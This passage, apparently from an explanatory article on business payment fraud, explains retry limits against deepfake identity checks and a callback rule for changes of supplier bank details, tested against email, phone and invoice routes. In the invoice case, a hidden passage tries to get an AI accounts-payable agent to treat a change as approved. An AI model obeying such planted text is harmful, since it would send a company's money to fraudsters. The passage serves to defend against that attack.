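Attackers can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds. In Hong Kong, a group with eight identity cards applied for 90 loans, tried 54 times to register bank accounts, and used deepfakes to trick facial recognition at least 20 times, according to RTTNews' *Hong Kong-based Multinational Company Loses $25 Mln In Deepfake Scam*. A lender should limit attempts per document and per device. It also needs another route for genuine customers who fail, such as a branch visit. That route has to be as strict as the app, or attackers will fail on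 purpose to reach it.

### One change of bank details, three routes

Suppose the wholesaler adopts a rule that new bank details take effect only after an employee has confirmed them with the supplier, using contact details the wholesaler held before the request arrived. The payment system keeps the new account inactive until then.

An attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox and emails an employee at a customer from the supplier's real address. The message continues an earlier conversation about an invoice and asks for payment to a new account. A reply asking whether the request is genuine would only reach the attacker. The employee instead calls the number in the original contract and asks the supplier to read out its current account number. This is safer than reading out the new number and asking whether it is right, since a busy person might just say yes. The supplier gives the old number,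 so the employee knows the request is fraudulent and doesn't pay.

The next request comes by telephone. The caller sounds like the supplier's usual contact and the display shows the right number, but callers can fake both. The employee hangs up and dials the number on file. This way, the employee doesn't have to decide whether the voice was cloned, and a genuine caller is delayed by only a few minutes.

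The last request is in an invoice that the wholesaler's AI accounts-payable agent reads. The invoice also contains a hidden passage claiming that the change is already approved. The agent's account can propose a change but can't activate it, mark it as confirmed or edit the supplier's phone number. Even if the agent follows the hidden passage, it can only add a task to the employee's list. The employee then makes the same call, using the number in the supplier's record, not the one on the invoice.

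The rule covers all three because it never relies on evidence that came with the request. It can still fail if the attacker controls the supplier's phone line, has an accomplice in the supplier's accounts office or changed the number on file months earlier. To guard against the last of these, the wholesaler should confirm any change to a phone number through the old number or another known contact.

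The checks cost little in staff time. If the wholesaler receives 24 such requests a year and each takes 15 minutes to check, including unanswered calls, the work takes six hours a year, or $240 at $40 an hour. Preventing one loss of $123,000, the FBI's average for business email compromise, would pay for more than 500 years of calls. A few very large losses probably raise that average, though.

The delay matters more, because a change may wait a day or two if the supplier's contact is away, and a payment may be late. The wholesaler can avoid most late payments by calling when the request arrives instead of when the invoice is due, and by telling suppliers about the rule when they sign their contracts. Managers also have to let staff miss a payment deadline while they wait for an answer, because a fraudster will nearly always say that the payment is urgent.
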